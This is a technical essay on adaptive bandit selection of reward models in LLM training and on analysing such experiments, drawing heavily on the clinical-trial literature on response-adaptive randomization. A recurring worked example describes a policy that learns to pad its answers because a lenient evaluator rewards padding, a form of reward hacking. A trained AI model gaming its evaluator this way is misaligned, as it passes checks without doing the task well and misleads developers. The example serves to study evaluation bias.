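For the evaluator that labels half the batches, a window of about 100 is a reasonable compromise. But the same window contains only about five results from an evaluator at a 5% floor, and a noise level of 0.13 would hide most realistic differences. Without the floor, an evaluator with a 0.5% chance of selection per batch would have no results in 61% of such windows. A selector that forgets therefore needs a floor, or some parallel scoring, to replace the evidence it discards. A growing bonus like Taberner-Miller's also brings neglected options back, though in the example above only after 54 batches.

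Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how fast a bandit should forget in the worst case. They measure the total amount of change by adding up, over all rounds, the largest change in any option's average reward:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_{k,i+1}-\mu_{k,i}\right|\ \le\ V$$

Here $\mu_{k,i}$ is the average reward of option $k$ in round $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $V$ is the *variation budget*, an upper limit on the total change. They measure regret against an oracle that picks the best option separately in every round. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee with $K$ options is

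$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

With fixed rewards, total regret is about $\sqrt{KT}$, which grows more slowly. If $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, no algorithm can push average regret per round below some fixed positive level.

Rexp3, from Besbes and colleagues, comes close to this limit by running Exp3 and restarting it every $\Delta$ rounds. Learning from scratch after each restart adds regret of about $\sqrt{K\Delta}$, so the $T/\Delta$ restarts add about $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$ in total. Changes between restarts add at most about $\Delta V$. The two terms are equal when $\Delta$ is about $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and substituting this value into either one gives the formula above.

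LASeR's GSM8K experiments use four reward models and 4,200 batches. For a run of that size, if the selector reward drifts by a total of $V = 1$, the published settings for Rexp3 restart it every 461 batches and give each reward model at least a 2.1% chance of selection. If the reward instead climbs from 0 to 1 in each of ten passes and drops back at each of the nine resets, $V$ is 19. Rexp3 then restarts every 65 batches and the minimum chance rises to 5.6%, which guarantees each reward model an average of about four uses between restarts.

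In that second case, the budget includes changes that never affect which reward model is best, because the reward level shifts for all of them together. Subtracting a batch average or a reference evaluator's reward from the selector's input would remove most of this shared shift, so the selector could use older observations. The designer also has to choose $V$ in advance, but rarely knows how much the rewards will drift.

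Change detection avoids that choice. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector with any ordinary bandit algorithm and restarts the algorithm when the detector finds a change. It also forces the algorithm to keep trying a fixed set of options, because a change in an unused option would go undetected. The number of results needed for detection is inversely proportional to the square of the change. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a drop of 0.2 reaches twice its standard error after about nine results. An evaluator at a 5% floor would take about 180 batches to collect nine results, and about 720 to collect the 36 needed for a drop of 0.1.

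DAL did better than rival methods in simulations and on real data, including some with gradual drift. But when Gerogiannis and colleagues made the environment change in random steps, DAL did better than a discounting algorithm if the steps were small and worse if they were large. Their theoretical guarantee covers only sudden changes that are far enough apart to detect. In reward-model selection, a provider's update to a judge fits that description better than the policy's gradual change does. LASeR's resets are also sudden, but they happen at known times, so a selector could restart on schedule without a detector.

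All this theory has trouble with endogenous drift. Besbes and colleagues assume that average rewards don't depend on the algorithm's past choices. In the earlier example of two selectors, one policy learned to pad nearly all its answers because its selector happened to try the padding evaluator first. After the two initial trials, that evaluator gave the lowest available loss in every batch, so the selector had no regret by the usual measure. That measure compares each choice with the alternatives at that point and ignores the better policy the selector could have trained.

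### Low regret and valid comparisons

Even when rewards don't depend on past choices, a selection algorithm can meet the best possible regret bound and still leave a record in which one evaluator falsely appears better. In the two-phase example, the evaluators are equally good, so neither choice loses any reward and regret is zero, but their pooled averages differ by 0.143.

The opposite failure is a rule that chooses well but collects too little data to show which option is better. In the simulation by Villar and colleagues, the unprotected rule gave 78% of patients the better treatment, as a low-regret algorithm should. But it could demonstrate the difference in only 37% of trials, because few patients received the other treatment for comparison. A selector that discards old results to make better current choices worsens this problem, because it has fewer results left to compare. A developer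 can partly avoid the conflict by keeping the full record for later analysis while the selector uses only recent results.

How often a selector used each evaluator is also a poor guide to quality. Pin and colleagues note that when two treatments are equally good, Thompson sampling can end up giving one of them any share between 0 and 1, and with normally distributed outcomes every share is equally likely in the long run. A selector that used one evaluator for 80% of batches may therefore have found a better one, or the evaluators may have been equally good. For LASeR's choices on WildChat, the reward models' separate RewardBench scores supported the first explanation, but we could not have told which was right from the usage figures alone.

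## Comparing evaluators after adaptive selection

At the end of a training run, a developer may want to know which evaluator did best, perhaps to reuse it or to drop a bad one from the pool. Pooled averages can't reliably show this when the selector reward has drifted. Several other methods do better, though most need the allocation probability for each round as well as the rewards. All of them compare selector rewards, so when that reward is the training loss, even a perfect analysis only measures how well each evaluator agrees with the policy.

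### Comparing within phases

A *stratified analysis* divides the run into periods in which the allocation probabilities stayed constant, compares the evaluators within each period, and averages the differences. In the earlier two-phase example, the pooled averages differed by 0.143, but both evaluators succeeded 30% of the time in phase 1 and 60% in phase 2, so the stratified difference is zero however the phases are weighted.

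The analyst still has to choose how much weight to give each phase. Weighting the phases by the precision of their differences gives the least noisy estimate. Here, phase 1 gets 76% of the weight because evaluator 2 has only ten results in phase 2. The combined difference has a standard error of 0.080, compared with the 0.077 assumed in the usual pooled test, so removing the bias loses little precision in this case.

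The weights matter more if the difference changes between phases. If evaluator 1 were ahead by 0.1 in phase 1 and behind by 0.1 in phase 2, precision weighting would give it an average lead of about 0.05, while equal weighting would give an average difference of zero. An analyst can check for this by regressing the differences on time. *Testing for trends in online experiments* (2026) recommends this for website experiments but warns that estimates from neighbouring periods are often correlated, which makes the usual standard errors wrong. It instead uses a jackknife, which measures uncertainty by repeating the calculation with a different part of the data left out each time.

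Stratifying is harder when the probabilities never stay constant, as in BayesianRouter, where they differ from pair to pair even within a batch.

### Weighting by inverse probability

Inverse weighting allows the probabilities to change in every round. It divides each reward by the probability with which the selector had chosen that evaluator, then averages over all $T$ rounds:

$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{a_{k,i}}{\pi_{k,i}}\,y_i$$

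Here $a_{k,i}$ is 1 if the selector chose evaluator $k$ in round $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the selector reward. Exp3 uses the same weights to correct for choosing some evaluators more often than others. On average, each round contributes the reward that evaluator $k$ would have earned in that round, whether rewards were generally high or low at the time.

| | Successes | Allocation probability | Weight | Weighted successes |
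|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1, phase 1 | 15 | 0.5 | 2 | 30 |
| Evaluator 1, phase 2 | 54 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 60 |
| Evaluator 2, phase 1 | 15 | 0.5 | 2 | 30 |
| Evaluator 2, phase 2 | 6 | 0.1 | 10 | 60 |

Each evaluator has a weighted total of 90 over 200 rounds, so both averages are 0.45, the true average success rate over the run.

The drawback is that the estimates are noisier. One more success for evaluator 2 in phase 2 would raise its average by 0.05, while one more for evaluator 1 would add less than 0.006. The estimates also depend on how many times the selector happens to use each evaluator. Suppose it used evaluator 2 in 13 rounds of phase 2, and evaluator 2 succeeded in eight of them. Evaluator 2's estimate would jump to 0.55, although eight out of 13 is close to the true 60%.

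*Augmented* inverse weighting reduces this noise. It starts from a prediction $\hat m_{k,i}$ of the reward in each round and applies the weight only to the prediction's error:

$$\hat m_{k,i}+\frac{a_{k,i}}{\pi_{k,i}}\left(y_i-\hat m_{k,i}\right)$$

If the prediction for phase 2 is 0.6, the same 13 uses give an estimate of 0.46 instead of 0.55. The formula has the same form as the earlier correction for a biased judge with occasional human audits. A poor prediction adds noise but no bias, as long as it uses only results from earlier rounds.

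Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, prove that both versions are unbiased however the units change over time, whereas most earlier theory assumed that all units come from one unchanging population. They treat each unit's outcome under each treatment as a fixed number, so only the allocation is random. Their results also cover experiments that allocate treatments in groups, which suits BayesianRouter's batches of 64 pairs. However, BayesianRouter's centred reward for one pair depends on which reward models labelled the rest of the batch, which the theory doesn't allow for. An analyst could avoid this problem by using the raw losses, if the training code records them before updating the policy.

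An unbiased estimate is not enough for a reliable confidence interval. In one of Li and Zhao's simulations, both arms' outcomes rose throughout 200 rounds, and the better arm led by about 100 on average. After 50 rounds of equal allocation, the bandit increasingly favoured the leader. When the trailing arm's selection probability fell to about 7% by the end, 95% intervals contained the true difference in 94.5% of runs. When it fell below 1%, the intervals were twice as wide but contained the true difference in only 75% of runs. In that case, the trailing arm was selected in only about two of the last 150 rounds, too few to show how much its outcomes had risen.

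Thompson sampling adds a practical difficulty because it never calculates its allocation probabilities. An analyst who has the saved distributions can estimate those probabilities by repeating the random draw many times. Estimating a 1% probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 draws.

### Randomization tests

A *randomization test* checks whether the observed difference between two evaluators is unusual for this particular selector. Simon and Simon (2011) developed a general version for adaptive trials in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*.

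1. Compute the difference between the evaluators' average rewards in the real run.
2. List the rewards in the order in which they occurred, without the evaluators' names.
3. Restart the selector and let it choose an evaluator for round 1 by its usual random rule. Give that evaluator the recorded reward for round 1, whichever evaluator really earned it.
4. Update the selector, let it choose for round 2, and continue to the end of the list.
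5. Compute the difference in average rewards for this imaginary run.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of imaginary runs with a difference at least as large as the real one.

If the choice of evaluator makes no difference, the run would have produced the same rewards under any sequence of choices. Every hypothetical run then contains the real trend with its actual timing, and the selector reacts to it as it normally would, so the test needs no model of the trend.

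Suppose the selector in the two-phase example divides phase 1 equally between the evaluators, then gives each batch in phase 2 a 90% chance of going to the one with the higher success rate, with a coin toss to settle a tie. The usual test on the gap of 0.143 gives a p-value of about 0.06. In the imaginary runs, one evaluator or the other always gets most of the good phase, so about 80% of them have a gap at least that large. The randomization test therefore gives a p-value of about 0.8, which correctly indicates that the gap is ordinary.

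Rosenberger points out in *Randomization Tests* that this differs from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels and assumes the observations are exchangeable. Simon and Simon show why the distinction matters. Suppose ten patients are split evenly between two equally effective treatments, and the next 40 all receive whichever did better. If prognosis improves so fast that every later patient does better than the first ten, the neglected treatment's five results are all among the ten worst. Under a permutation test, the probability of all five ranking that low is below 0.00012, but this design produces that result every time.

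In their simulated trials of 50 patients, where outcomes rose by ten standard deviations from start to finish, a standard rank test at the 5% level had a type I error rate of 20.5%, compared with 5.0% for the randomization test. Villar and colleagues applied the randomization test to trials that assigned patients using the forward-looking Gittins index. The table gives type I error for trials of 100 patients, and power for trials of 150 in which the success rates started at 30% and 70%.

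| Rise in success rate | Type I error, randomization test | Power, adjusted Fisher test | Power, randomization test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 81% | 61% |
| 8 points | 4.8% | 90% | 61% |
| 16 points | 4.5% | 95% | 60% |
| 24 points | 4.5% | 98% | 59% |

The type I error rate stayed between 4.5% and 4.8% under every trend, but the test lost 20 points of power even when there was no trend. Equal allocation would have had 99% power. The loss is smaller with milder rules. In Simon and Simon's 100-patient trials with no trend, the randomization test had 85% power, compared with 90% for a standard test after equal allocation.

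The computation is manageable because only the selector has to run again, not the policy. For Exp3, 500 simulated runs of 4,200 batches need only simple arithmetic. A randomized version of LinUCB would take about a month on one machine if each batch took the 1.27 seconds that Nguyen and colleagues measured for LASeR's matrix calculations, but the runs could be split across many machines.

Comparing four evaluators takes six pairwise tests, and each one adds a chance of a false positive. *Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials* (Robertson and Wason, 2019) shows that the usual z-test can have too high an error rate in adaptive trials even after a Bonferroni correction, which holds each test to a stricter level. The paper's alternative guarantees control of the overall error rate for normally distributed outcomes, but it loses a lot of power when the allocation probabilities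 are extreme.

### Selectors that don't randomize

Inverse weighting and randomization tests both fail with LinUCB, which LASeR uses by default, because LinUCB's allocation probabilities are all 0 or 1. An evaluator with a probability of 0 has no reward in that round, and weighting can't supply the missing value. If an evaluator averaged 0.6 over the tenth of the batches that LinUCB gave it, the inverse-weighted estimate would be 0.06, which mostly measures how often LinUCB used it.

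The randomization test fails because every simulated rerun repeats the real run exactly. The observed difference is then the only one possible, so the p-value is always 1. LASeR starts LinUCB from random values, so new starting values could produce some different runs. But the influence of these values shrinks as results accumulate, and nobody has tested whether they would change the choices enough to make the test useful.

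*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) mentions a workaround for UCB, which is to estimate each option's selection probability from how often the algorithm chose it in the past, with a minimum so that no weight becomes too large. The paper warns that this may not produce the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals need. Randomizing from the start is better, for instance by using Exp3 or by adding an allocation floor to LinUCB.

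### Adjusting for the trend in a model

A regression model can adjust for drift without randomization by predicting the reward from the evaluator and whatever is changing, such as the date or prompt difficulty. For success-or-failure outcomes, Villar and colleagues use a logistic model in which time, a patient characteristic and the treatment each shift the log-odds of success.

In the patient-drift simulation, including the patients' prognosis in the model cut the Gittins rule's type I error rate from about 17% to about 6%. This worked because the researchers had measured the characteristic that was changing.

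Extreme allocations cause a problem called *separation*. If a treatment fails in all five of its patients and the selector then drops it, the model fits best when that treatment's log-odds of success are minus infinity, so software returns a huge, unstable number. Firth's correction adds a penalty that keeps the estimate finite. For a single group, this is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure, which turns 0 out of 5 into an estimated success rate of 8%. In one set of Villar and colleagues' simulations, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the treatment effect from 18.2 to 0.8 and raised the type I error rate from an overcautious 1.4% to 4.6%, close to the target.

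A correct model also preserves more power than a randomization test. With a 16-point trend and success rates starting at 30% and 70%, the model detected the difference in 74% of trials and the randomization test in 60%.

It is hard to know whether the model is correct. Testing for a trend first is unreliable. Even when the success rate rose by 24 percentage points over 100 patients, the fitted time trend was significant in only 40% of trials with equal allocation and 18% with the Gittins rule. Training runs can also have trends that a straight line fits poorly. If the selector reward climbs from 0 to 1 in each of ten passes and drops back each time, a straight line through the whole run explains only 1% of the variation. Fitting a separate level for each short block of batches would follow the shape much better, but that amounts to a stratified analysis.

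Regression can be used on LASeR's existing records because it doesn't require random selection. But it does require evaluators that labelled data at similar times. If one evaluator labelled the whole first pass and the others started in the second, we can only extrapolate how the others would have done in the first.

### Adaptive weights

Inverse weighting can give an unbiased average that is not normally distributed. Hadad and colleagues demonstrate this with two equal options and no drift. Their experiment splits the data 50/50 in the first half and 90/10 in favour of the leader in the second. An option's estimate is precise if it leads at half-time, because it then gets plenty of data, and noisy if it trails. Over many experiments, this mixture of precise and noisy estimates has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so normal confidence intervals are unreliable.

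To correct for this, they give less weight to the noisy rounds. They multiply each augmented score by an extra weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the extra weights. In the simplest version, the extra weight is the square root of the allocation probability, which makes every round contribute equally to the variance. In simulations with three options, the resulting intervals had roughly correct coverage, even when the worst option had only about 50 results in 100,000 rounds.

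But these weights bring back the time-trend bias. In phase 2 of the two-phase example, the extra weight is $\sqrt{0.9}$ for evaluator 1 and $\sqrt{0.1}$ for evaluator 2, so phase 2, the better phase, counts for more in evaluator 1's average. The estimates are 0.472 and 0.393, so more than half of the false difference that plain inverse weighting eliminated has returned. Hadad and colleagues assume that the outcome distributions stay fixed, and Li and Zhao warn that such reweighting can be biased when those distributions change.

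Using the same extra weights for both evaluators fixes the problem in the example, because the difference is zero in each phase before averaging. Hadad and colleagues note that weighting the difference directly may be more robust to changing conditions, and they credit the argument to Zhang, Janson and Murphy's work on batched bandits. But they preferred separate weights, which gave more power in their drift-free simulations.

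Batch-wise estimation extends this idea by dividing the difference in each batch by that batch's standard error, adding the results, and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of batches. The selector fixes its probabilities before each batch, so if the evaluators are equal, each standardized difference has roughly a standard normal distribution whatever happened earlier. This holds however the general level changes between batches. In the two-phase example, with each phase as one batch, the test keeps about 96% of the signal that the best weighting would give. But every batch needs enough results from both evaluators, and the ten results from evaluator 2 in phase 2 are few for a normal approximation.

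### Confidence sequences

Developers usually watch a training run as it happens, but an ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only at one planned moment. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. A developer can therefore check the results after each batch and stop at any time.

Hadad and colleagues compare their method with confidence sequences around ordinary averages. The sequences require a limit on how large or variable the rewards can be, but they don't restrict how the algorithm chooses, so they also work with UCB. Their drawback without drift is that the intervals are often wide.

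With drift, such a sequence can be valid but estimate the wrong quantity, which is the average reward level in the rounds where the selector used that evaluator. In the two-phase example, this average is 0.493 for one evaluator and 0.35 for the other. If the same pattern continued at a larger scale, the intervals would eventually separate. They would still be valid for the two averages, but those averages aren't comparable.

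A sequence built from augmented inverse-weighted scores can estimate the difference between the two evaluators over the same rounds, but only if the selector is randomized. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) develops time-uniform intervals for experiments on long-term treatment effects. Before each round, its algorithm uses earlier data to fix the predictions and allocation probabilities. It then records the round's score and never recalculates it, even if later data improve the predictions.

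A simulation by Li and Zhao shows the danger of letting predictions use the outcomes they are meant to predict. In a non-adaptive trial of 2,000 units, they predicted outcomes with random forests, a flexible machine-learning method. When the forests learned from all the data, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 69% of the time. When each prediction used only earlier units, the intervals contained it at least 96% of the time.

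### When the choice of evaluator changes the policy

The randomization test copies the reward for batch 500 into every imaginary run, but that reward came from a policy trained on the labels of the first 499 batches, and different evaluators would have produced a different policy. The test's null hypothesis is therefore that the choice of evaluator affected neither the reward for its own batch nor any later reward. This is almost certainly false in a training run, because the labels are used to update the policy.

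Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show which evaluator judges better. The evaluator with the higher average may have labelled more pairs correctly, or it may have agreed more with the policy's mistakes. Its average may also be higher because it was used in batches that earlier training with another evaluator had made easy. The test also doesn't control the error rate for the narrower question of whether two evaluators would have received the same reward in the same batch.

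Simon and Simon's proof requires that, given the earlier outcomes, each new outcome doesn't depend on earlier treatment assignments. They tested one violation, in which a patient's expected outcome rose with the current probability of receiving the new treatment. The type I error rate was only 6.4%. This is somewhat reassuring for trials, where doctors might delay enrolling patients until the odds of receiving the new treatment improve. It provides little evidence about training, where the effects of successive choices can accumulate and last for the rest of the run.

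Inverse weighting depends less on this condition. Li and Zhao's theory assumes that an outcome depends only on the current assignment, so their intervals don't automatically apply. But in each round the policy already exists when the selector randomly chooses an evaluator, so the weighted average is still correct for the immediate reward. It estimates how the evaluators would have compared in each batch, given the policy this run had reached by then.

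That quantity can be misleading even when it is estimated perfectly. In the earlier example of two selectors, one policy had shifted by $m=4$ toward padding its answers after six batches. In the next batch, the padding evaluator would produce a loss of about 0.01 and the careful evaluator a loss of about 3.05. An unbiased analysis would correctly show that the padding evaluator had a large advantage in selector reward. In the other selector's run, the same analysis would show an equally large advantage for the careful evaluator.

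*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) models rewards that depend on past choices. It studies health apps that repeatedly decide whether to send someone a prompt, for example to exercise. Prompts lose their effect with repetition and regain it after a rest. The method keeps every action's probability within set limits, which preserved high statistical power on data from two trials without much loss of reward. But it assumes that an action's effectiveness depends only on its own use, according to a known rule, and it pools results from many participants. In a training run, using any evaluator can change the rewards of the others, the rule is unknown, and there is only one policy.

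### Audits, repeated runs and switchbacks

Audit labels on logged answers can show which evaluator judges better. After training, the developer draws preference pairs at random from the log, has people judge them, and runs every evaluator on the same pairs. The log no longer changes, so drift can't favour an evaluator that the selector used at a good time. This works even if the selector was LinUCB, because the randomness comes from drawing the pairs. By the earlier calculation, about 110 shared pairs would distinguish evaluators as far apart as the best and worst in Wu and Lu's replay. Auditing 110 pairs from each third of the run would also show whether a gap of that size had opened or closed.

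A bandit algorithm can reduce the computation needed to test many evaluators. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) uses a form of UCB to decide which language model to test next on a fixed benchmark. The algorithm chooses the model deterministically but draws the questions at random from those the model hasn't answered. Each question's probability is therefore known, so a correction like augmented inverse weighting keeps the accuracy estimates unbiased. The method saved up to 46% of model calls compared with UCB alone. A finished log is also a fixed set, so the same approach should work for evaluators.

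The log contains only answers that this policy wrote. In the padding example, a sample of 110 late pairs would include only about four that could reveal the padding evaluator's flaw, because nearly all the others contain two padded answers. To find the flaw, the audit has to include early pairs or answers from other policies.

Repeated training runs measure an evaluator's effect on the finished policy, which audits can't do. The developer starts several runs from the same policy, randomly assigns an evaluator or a selector to each, and tests the final policies on trusted questions. Delayed effects stay within each run, so they don't distort the comparison. LASeR's average scores varied by less than 0.3 points between random seeds. If 0.3 is the standard deviation, a difference of 0.5 points would be twice its standard error with about three runs per evaluator, while a difference of 0.2 points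 would need 18 runs per evaluator. At roughly six hours per run, 18 runs for each of two evaluators would take over 200 hours.

Short branches from existing runs take less computation, and they can separate an evaluator's immediate effect from the effect of using it for a long time. *Testing for trends in online experiments* describes a similar design for websites, where some users get a change continuously and others get it only at one moment. The difference between the two groups shows how the effect builds up. In training, the padding evaluator could label one batch for a policy it has trained for five batches, and one for a copy of the starting policy. In the earlier example, the losses would be about 0.002 and 0.31. The evaluator judges both batches the same way, so the whole difference comes from what the policy has learned from it.

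A *switchback* design divides a single run into periods and randomly chooses one evaluator for each. It often ignores the first batches of a period so that the previous evaluator's effects can fade. *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments* (2025) studies experiments of this general kind, which repeatedly randomize the treatment of one unit. It estimates treatment effects by regression, with the random assignment as the only source of randomness. Such experiments can reveal both immediate and delayed effects. For a selector, the regression would predict each batch's reward from the current evaluator and those used in the preceding batches. With four evaluators and ten earlier batches, it would need 33 coefficients plus an intercept.

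Switchbacks work best when delayed effects fade quickly. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will keep padding them even if the developer leaves ten batches out of the analysis, and a regression that covers only the previous ten batches would miss damage done a hundred batches ago. Restoring a saved copy of the policy before each switch would completely remove the earlier evaluator's influence, but the experiment would then be a series of short branches instead of one continuous training run.

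## Whether adaptive selection is worth its cost

Adaptive selection makes it harder to tell afterwards which option was better, and every remedy takes extra data or computation. Medical statisticians disagree about whether the benefits of response-adaptive randomization (RAR) justify these drawbacks. Robertson and colleagues quote Thall's advice to anyone planning a trial, "Just Say No", but they also report other statisticians' view that adaptive designs are often both more efficient and more ethical than balanced ones. Most of these judgments are based on particular rules in particular kinds of trial, so they depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

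### The ECMO trial

The trial that did most to discredit RAR enrolled 12 critically ill newborns in Michigan in the 1980s. Doctors compared conventional treatment with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They assigned treatments by the *randomized play-the-winner* rule. In its simplest form, the rule works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Doctors draw a ball to choose each baby's treatment, then put it back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

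Eleven babies received ECMO and survived. The one baby on conventional treatment died. Under this rule such a split is not a freak result. After one survival on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment, the urn holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. If ECMO keeps succeeding, the chance that the next ten babies all receive it is

$$\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\dots\times\frac{12}{13}=\frac{3}{13}\approx 23\%$$

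The whole comparison rested on one baby. Had that baby lived, the trial would have found no difference between the treatments.

The lopsided result helped motivate a second ECMO trial. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* reports that Ware chose an adaptive design for it on ethical grounds, while conceding that concurrent controls would have given stronger evidence. Robertson and colleagues, however, classify that trial's randomization as fixed. Trialists then made little use of RAR for about 20 years.

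Proschan and Evans still open with the ECMO trial in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2020). Viele (2026), in *Response Adaptive Randomization*, accepts many of their points about play-the-winner rules but replies that modern trials have little in common with those rules. Viele works for Berry Consultants, which designs adaptive trials, and so has an interest in the answer, but the reply is still fair. A later trial of the drug fluoxetine used the same urn rule but began with equal allocation, which guards against an uneven split like the one in the Michigan trial.

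### Two treatments

In a trial of two treatments, assigning more patients to one group leaves fewer for the other. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, 200 patients split 150 to 50 give no more precision than 150 patients split equally. Future patients therefore wait longer for an answer or get a less reliable one. Korn and Freidlin raised this objection in *Outcome-adaptive randomization: is it useful?* (2011), and Thall and colleagues also found lower power in their simulations.

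*A historical note*, published in 2026, includes a previously unpublished reply to Korn and Freidlin. According to the reply, they simulated only one adaptive procedure, a modified form of Thompson's rule, but drew a conclusion about all of them, even though another improves on standard designs in some of the same scenarios.

Robertson and colleagues add that equal allocation doesn't always maximize power. When outcomes are successes or failures, the most powerful split gives more patients to the treatment whose outcomes vary more. It gives 62% of patients to the better treatment when success rates are 10% and 40%, but 62% to the worse one when they are 60% and 90%, which would be hard to justify to the patients. In both cases, the gain in precision over equal allocation is small, equivalent to enrolling about 6% more patients.

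Robertson and colleagues show what is at stake for patients in the trial by simulating a 200-patient trial with no early stopping and success rates of 25% and 35%.

| Rule | Average successes | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 60 | 6.9% |
| Adaptive rule aiming at the RSIHR split | 61 | 0.3% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% |
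| Forward-looking Gittins index, blocks of 5 | 66 | 11.1% |
| Always the better treatment | 70 | 0% |

In a trial of 200 patients, the rule designed to protect power helps one more patient than coin tosses would. Thompson sampling helps five more on average, but in about one trial in 40, at least 182 more patients get the worse treatment than the better one. Such a trial would have about 51 successes, nine fewer than with coin tosses. Robertson and colleagues point out that this risk shrinks as the difference between the treatments grows. Once the better treatment's success rate passes about 40%, all the adaptive rules they tried are less likely than coin tosses to give many more patients the worse treatment.

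Some of the worst results come from adapting too early. Viele considers a trial that updates its allocation after two patients per treatment, with a prior that favours extreme success rates. If one treatment has succeeded twice and the other has failed twice, the model gives a 98% probability that the successful one is better. If both treatments actually succeed half the time, this happens in one trial out of eight, and the trial may then assign very few patients to the treatment that failed.

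Advocates and critics of RAR nearly agree about two-arm trials. Viele avoids RAR in most of them because its benefits there may not justify the extra operational and regulatory burden. One exception is PROSpect, a trial in children with respiratory distress, whose designers put unusual weight on treating the participants well. The practical guide *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* also favours fixed or fairly restricted allocation for two arms.

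### Several treatments and a control

A trial with several treatments can assign fewer patients to the less effective ones without shrinking the control group. Suppose 500 patients are divided among a control and four treatments. An equal split puts 100 in each group. If an adaptive trial instead ends with 150 on the control, 200 on the best treatment and 50 on each of the others, the variance of the estimated difference between the best treatment and the control is 42% lower. An equal split would need about 860 patients to match that variance.

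The gain disappears if the control group shrinks. In Viele's example, 300 patients receive the best treatment and 50 receive the control. The variance of that comparison is 17% higher than under an equal split, even though it includes 350 patients and the equal split includes only 200.

Critics of adaptive randomization cite Wathen and Thall's 2017 simulations of five-arm trials, in which several common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal randomization to select a superior treatment. Robertson and colleagues respond that those rules were all variants of one procedure. Viele uses the paper to illustrate the danger of letting the control group shrink.

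The case for RAR is therefore strongest when a trial has several treatments, protects the control group's share of patients and only needs to find the best treatment. RAR is a disadvantage when the trial has to reach a firm conclusion about every treatment. In the 500-patient example, when RAR assigns few patients to a treatment, the comparison of that treatment with the control has a variance a third higher than under an equal split.

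Even in the favourable case, a simpler design may do as well. Viele reports becoming less enthusiastic about RAR after working on a 2024 comparison of RAR with trials that only drop the treatments least likely to be the best. The two approaches performed about equally well in the examples studied. The simpler design also keeps the allocation ratio between the remaining treatments constant, so a time trend can't favour one of them. For two-arm trials, the statistician Christopher Jennison has suggested that a fixed 3:2 split with planned early stopping may be comparable to RAR with early stopping. Robertson, Lee and colleagues discuss this point in their rejoinder to the commentaries on their review.

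### The duty to patients

Thompson proposed adaptive allocation to avoid "sacrificing patients" to the worse treatment. Donald Berry, the method's best-known advocate, tells this history in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* and finds it ironic that critics have called using Thompson's idea in real trials unethical.

The criticism depends on *equipoise*, the uncertainty about which treatment is better that makes it fair to let chance decide. When a trial gives the next patient an 80% chance of one treatment, that uncertainty seems to be gone, yet one patient in five is still assigned to the other. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) calls the shift in odds a partial response for this reason, and notes that its justification depends on total harms and benefits across patients. A patient assigned to the worse treatment does not benefit from having had better odds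 of getting the other one.

Robertson and colleagues reply that equipoise can mean disagreement among experts, who need not be evenly split. Viele answers that fixed randomization assigns even more patients to the worse treatment than adaptive randomization does, and finds it odd to prefer harming more people unknowingly to harming fewer knowingly.

That answer assumes that the adaptive trial takes no more time than the fixed one and is at least as reliable. Viele places Hey and Kimmelman's *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?* (2015) in a literature mostly about two-arm trials, where helping participants can leave patients outside the trial worse off. How to weigh the two groups depends on the number of people waiting for the result, which statisticians call the *patient horizon*. Suppose RAR produces five more recoveries during a trial but lowers the chance of finding the better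 treatment from 80% to 70%. If that treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points, each future patient's chance of recovery falls by one percentage point on average. The loss outweighs the gain once there are more than 500 future patients. Heart disease has millions, but most patients with a rare childhood cancer may be in the trial.

### Modern trials

The large modern trials that use RAR combine it with other adaptations. The cancer trial I-SPY 2 adjusts allocation separately for each biomarker group of patients, much as a contextual bandit handles mathematics prompts separately from creative writing. It also moves successful treatments on to later testing, drops poor ones, and adds new ones. Robertson and colleagues consider this turnover the trial's main feature, so I-SPY 2's reputation is weak evidence for RAR alone. REMAP-CAP tests treatments for pneumonia caught outside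 hospital, and its investigators adapted it for COVID-19. Its analysis plan adjusts for time in 13-week blocks.

Few response-adaptive trials adjust for time trends. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, found 65 trials planned with RAR between 1985 and 2023. None of the 37 conventional trials that had results made this adjustment. Only 8 of 27 reports did so from *platform trials*, which can add and drop treatments as they run.

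Wilson and colleagues also found that trials ended with an average of 22% fewer participants than planned (median 17%). The comparison is with each trial's own plan, and many trials stopped early, so this doesn't show that RAR itself reduced enrolment by 22%. One trial counts as a 92% reduction because it studied a rare condition and recruited only four people. In 14 of the 64 reports, more patients received the best treatment than the worst, and no report showed the reverse. The comparison did not apply to 47 reports, often because no treatment worked.

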